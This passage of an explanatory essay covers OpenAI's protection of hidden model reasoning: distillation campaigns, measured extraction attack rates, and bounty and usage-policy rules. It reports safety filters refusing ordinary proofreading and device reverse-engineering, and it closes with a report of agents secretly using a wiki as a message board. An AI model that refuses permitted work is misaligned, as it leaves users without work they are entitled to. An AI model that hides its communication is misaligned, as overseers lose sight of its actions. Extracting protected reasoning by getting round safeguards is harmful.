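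The programme follows the rules of the security bounty, with additions, so the safe harbor presumably covers it too. Testers who find confidential data must stop and delete it. This rule probably applies to a leaked chain of thought, now that OpenAI calls at least some information about its models' reasoning proprietary. But a tester who stops at the first leak cannot show that it happens consistently, so a cautious researcher would have to ask OpenAI before repeating the test.

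The bounty is also of little use to people who want to study the reasoning itself, because OpenAI pays for information that helps it close leaks. If the leaked text showed that a model had identified its answer as false before giving it, the tester would have to keep the finding confidential until OpenAI allowed its release, and might already have deleted the evidence.

ITPro described this part of the programme under the heading "OpenAI targets IP protection" (intellectual property). The label suggests a commercial motive. In 2024 OpenAI accused users of circumventing safeguards, but in the bounty it grouped leaked reasoning with its other company secrets and listed harmful actions by agents separately. This evidence is limited, because the phrase "related to reasoning" is vague and could also cover details of how OpenAI trains its models, and because a company can own a text and still have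 safety reasons for hiding it. But OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how leaked reasoning would hurt a user, which is a notable gap in a programme about safety.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025 OpenAI accused competitors, including Chinese ones, of constantly trying to distil the leading American models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House official for AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had done so. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's researchers later rebutted the allegation, but it resurfaced in 2026.

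By the summer of 2026, the dispute had become a matter of national security in Washington. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report published in June, argued that American export controls had left China short of computing power and that its developers were looking for ways around the shortage. The report's subtitle described distillation as a Chinese campaign "to extract American AI capabilities".

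On 30 September OpenAI published its most detailed accusation, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to obtain "protected reasoning", OpenAI's new name for the raw chain of thought. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with a relevant extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI had stopped the activity by 28 July and banned or restricted fraudulent accounts.

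OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, but did not claim that everyone involved belonged to one group. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI also did not say how many of the users had a connection with Moonshot, which models they had targeted or how often they succeeded. The figure of 16,000 therefore counts attempts.

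Anthropic's accusation, also from September, was against Moonshot itself, while OpenAI had spoken of individuals associated with the company. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and recovered full reasoning traces from Claude models. These figures also come from the accuser's own records, which outsiders cannot examine.

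Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware reports no reply from Moonshot to the September accusations. The denial and the accusations could both be true if people connected with Moonshot collected reasoning in late July for a later model, or collected it but didn't use it.

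In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sided with the AI companies in an advisory that accused named firms of distilling models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies described requests spread over many accounts and resellers, automatic rerouting after a block, and attempts to extract the chain of thought. The advisory makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on data from AI companies such as OpenAI, which shared its findings through government channels.

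### The safety argument of November 2026

OpenAI defended its secrecy more fully on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A model that can find flaws in software could help an attacker, so OpenAI trains it to refuse some requests and puts filters around it. A second model trained on its outputs may gain the skill without the refusals or filters. Harmless outputs can also transfer dangerous skills, because defending a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

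This safety argument differs from the one OpenAI made when it released o1 in 2024, when it did not want customers to read unaligned text. In 2026 it was concerned about what another model would learn from the text, even if the text was innocent. The new argument better explains why OpenAI would guard the reasoning on a harmless puzzle. OpenAI also mentions protecting its commercial advantage, which leads to the same policy, so it is hard to tell from the company's conduct which concern matters more.

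The company tested the argument in an internal study. It trained copies of one pretrained model, the "students", on material from a stronger model. Some students learned from what users normally see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. Others also had the exact reasoning, and they generally did better on cybersecurity tests after this training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After further reinforcement learning, they kept their advantage when they could use more computing power to answer, which suggests that the advantage was smaller or absent with less.

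If the result holds, hiding the exact text makes a copied model less dangerous. But OpenAI ran the study and had an interest in the outcome, and the other students also learned from its model.

Research groups, including Javaheri and colleagues, reported in 2026 that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning, or a useful approximation of it, through commercial APIs. One group had told the companies about the weaknesses before submitting its paper. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses reported to it.

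OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. The company measured how often automated attackers that adapted their attempts could recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had new safeguards. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the results combined data from six attacking models.

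Ordinary users would have succeeded far less often than these attackers, and OpenAI's own test may not include every kind of attack. Still, two years of warnings and flagged prompts had not stopped a capable attacker from extracting the reasoning of OpenAI's flagship model. The large improvement came with changes to the product. OpenAI trained the new models to recognise and refuse extraction requests, used classifiers to check prompts and outputs, and restricted how customers could reuse reasoning in other conversations.

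### What this justifies for ordinary users

During the two busiest days of the July campaign, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, an average of fewer than four each. Anthropic's figures imply about 56 requests per account over ten days. An account that sends four suspicious prompts looks much like a curious subscriber's, which helps explain why OpenAI's filter reacts before an account has made hundreds of requests.

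A few prompts from one account are poor evidence of copying. OpenAI found the larger group by looking for related prompts across many accounts, and it strengthened its controls on new accounts and its monitoring of related networks. It could suspend users only when it has evidence of this kind, and otherwise just block the prompt. The American agencies made a similar distinction. They called distillation a legitimate technique and said the abuse lay in coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and evasion of the providers' controls, none of which is involved in asking a model once how it reached an answer.

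According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026 over unauthorised distillation, and the pace increased significantly over the summer. The article gives no error rate. If OpenAI were wrong about 1 account in 100, 10,000 actions in a week would include 100 against innocent customers. Those customers would need a working appeal, but some developers who lost accounts in 2024 and 2025 found it hard to get an answer from support.

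Some of the new protections also affect customers OpenAI does not suspect of wrongdoing. If a developer edits an earlier message in a conversation, the API now drops the reasoning that came after it. A program that shortens old messages to save money may therefore lose the model's reasoning and perhaps give worse answers.

O'Shei (2026), in a critical blog post titled *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, raised the more serious objection that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. It is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and an agent that goes wrong may delete files or send messages before anyone notices. OpenAI had made nearly the same point in 2024, when it said it wanted to monitor o1's chain of thought for signs of manipulation. Customers running agents bear much of the risk but cannot read the same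 text. Reasoning summaries help somewhat, but for o3, at least, OpenAI's forum staff acknowledged that they were often missing when the model used tools.

O'Shei does not explain how OpenAI could show customers the exact reasoning without also showing it to copyists. After the July campaign, this is a real difficulty. Checking customers' identities would only partly solve it, because a copyist can hire people with real documents.

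### Refusals in 2026

In August 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher published *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post about how models separate their reasoning from their answers. He asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to check the post's spelling and grammar. He wrote that it would not do so "because of safety filters", and included a screenshot. He instead used Kimi, a product of Moonshot, the company whose associates OpenAI would accuse a month later.

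Ronacher's text contained more that could trigger the filter than some of the 2024 requests did. It discussed how models had leaked their reasoning and reproduced the markers that separate reasoning from answers in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. But he was asking for proofreading, not for a model's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI had itself published the gpt-oss format. As with Riley Goodside's request in 2024, the filter apparently reacted to the subject rather than the task. Ronacher mentions no warning email or loss of access, and he reports only one refusal, so the case shows that such mistakes still happened but not how often.

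OpenAI's rules on hacking led to similar complaints in November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that a user called log4j claimed to have lost an OpenAI account after examining Samsung televisions with Codex, the company's programming tool. The stated reason was violating the rules on cyber abuse. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that nobody should be banned merely for reverse-engineering a device. He said the blocks were largely accidental and the company was fixing the problem.

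The television case is relevant because an employee publicly explained the blocks as a mistake. OpenAI gave the press no such explanation when asked about the o1 warnings. The case did not involve hidden reasoning, and the user's account of it is unconfirmed. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told a similar story and said that overcautious safeguards were pushing him towards other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to study a gas monitor on his propane tank.

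### The rules since 20 November 2026

OpenAI published new usage policies on 21 October, and they took effect on 20 November. They are the first to mention the hidden reasoning, and they prohibit customers from attempting to "extract protected reasoning through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards". A user can therefore break the rule without seeing any of the reasoning.

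OpenAI defined "protected reasoning" in its September post but does not define it in the policies, which also do not mention asking a model to explain its answer. On an ordinary reading, a plain question is not one of the three forbidden methods. But OpenAI's September 2024 emails treated some mentions of the reasoning as attempts to circumvent safeguards, and the new wording does not rule out that interpretation.

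The rest of the section bars customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce training material for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, whether for themselves or on someone else's behalf. Training material includes scores, rankings and corrections. OpenAI explicitly allows research, model evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries", but the restriction also covers evaluation outputs that somebody later uses or supplies for such training. Researchers who share large collections of a model's answers therefore need to take care over who receives them and why.

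Developers had already accepted broad restrictions in their contracts. In a copy of its business terms archived in June 2026, OpenAI bans model extraction and the use of "any method to extract data from the Services" that it does not permit through the API. The new clause is clearer for those customers but probably did not take away a right they had. It matters more to ChatGPT users, whose contract is OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and who can now find the hidden reasoning mentioned in the policies.

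OpenAI also kept its bans on "unsolicited safety testing" and on circumventing safeguards. A researcher who looks for leaked reasoning without an invitation seems to violate both, even though the bounty offers a reward for finding it. The best explanation is that announcing a reward counts as soliciting the testing, and that the bounty's safe harbor overrides conflicting agreements, as the November 2025 rules stated. OpenAI does not explain this in the usage policies.

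| What a researcher wants to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test or benchmark a model's answers | Allowed, unless the outputs help to train a competing model |
| Read reasoning summaries through the API | Allowed, but OpenAI may require the organisation to verify itself |
| Ask a model to explain its reasoning | Not mentioned in the usage policies, but a filter may block the prompt |
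| Report that a model leaked its reasoning | Up to $7,500 if the report meets the bounty's conditions |
| Get round safeguards to extract the reasoning | Banned, unless the bounty's safe harbor applies |
| Read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss | Allowed |
| Read the raw reasoning of a model OpenAI hosts | Only by arrangement with OpenAI |

OpenAI now also requires services that give other people direct access to its models to get its approval first. This should make it harder for people copying the models to hide behind a reseller, but researchers who reach several companies' models through one intermediary will need an account with OpenAI or another supplier if that intermediary does not get approval.

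Anyone who thinks OpenAI has enforced its policies wrongly can still appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or users.

### Access by arrangement

OpenAI can exempt partners from its usage policies. It considers the partner, the intended use and the safeguards, and may require a written agreement. An exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's only example is work for national security, law enforcement and intelligence, not research on reasoning.

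OpenAI has changed the terms of such access in Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives cybersecurity experts a model with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work. In late October it told individual members that it would train its models on their Daybreak Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had switched training off, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Those sessions may contain unreported flaws in other companies' products. After complaints, OpenAI promised a way to opt out but did not immediately explain how it would work. Individuals also lost access to Daybreak Blue through the API on 20 November unless they moved to a business account. The programme does not cover hidden reasoning, but a researcher with special access to that reasoning would also depend on terms that OpenAI can revise.

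In August 2026 METR published an independent investigation of OpenAI's agents. The report's title lists the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so METR presumably read at least some of what the agents wrote before acting, perhaps including text that OpenAI hides from customers.

METR is an established evaluator that had also tested o1 before its release. A graduate student or an anonymous user such as thebes could not expect the same access. OpenAI held the records, so METR depended on its cooperation, and other researchers cannot check the conclusions against the full records unless OpenAI gives them access too.

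OpenAI also has considerable control over when the public hears of an incident. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used the site as a message board.
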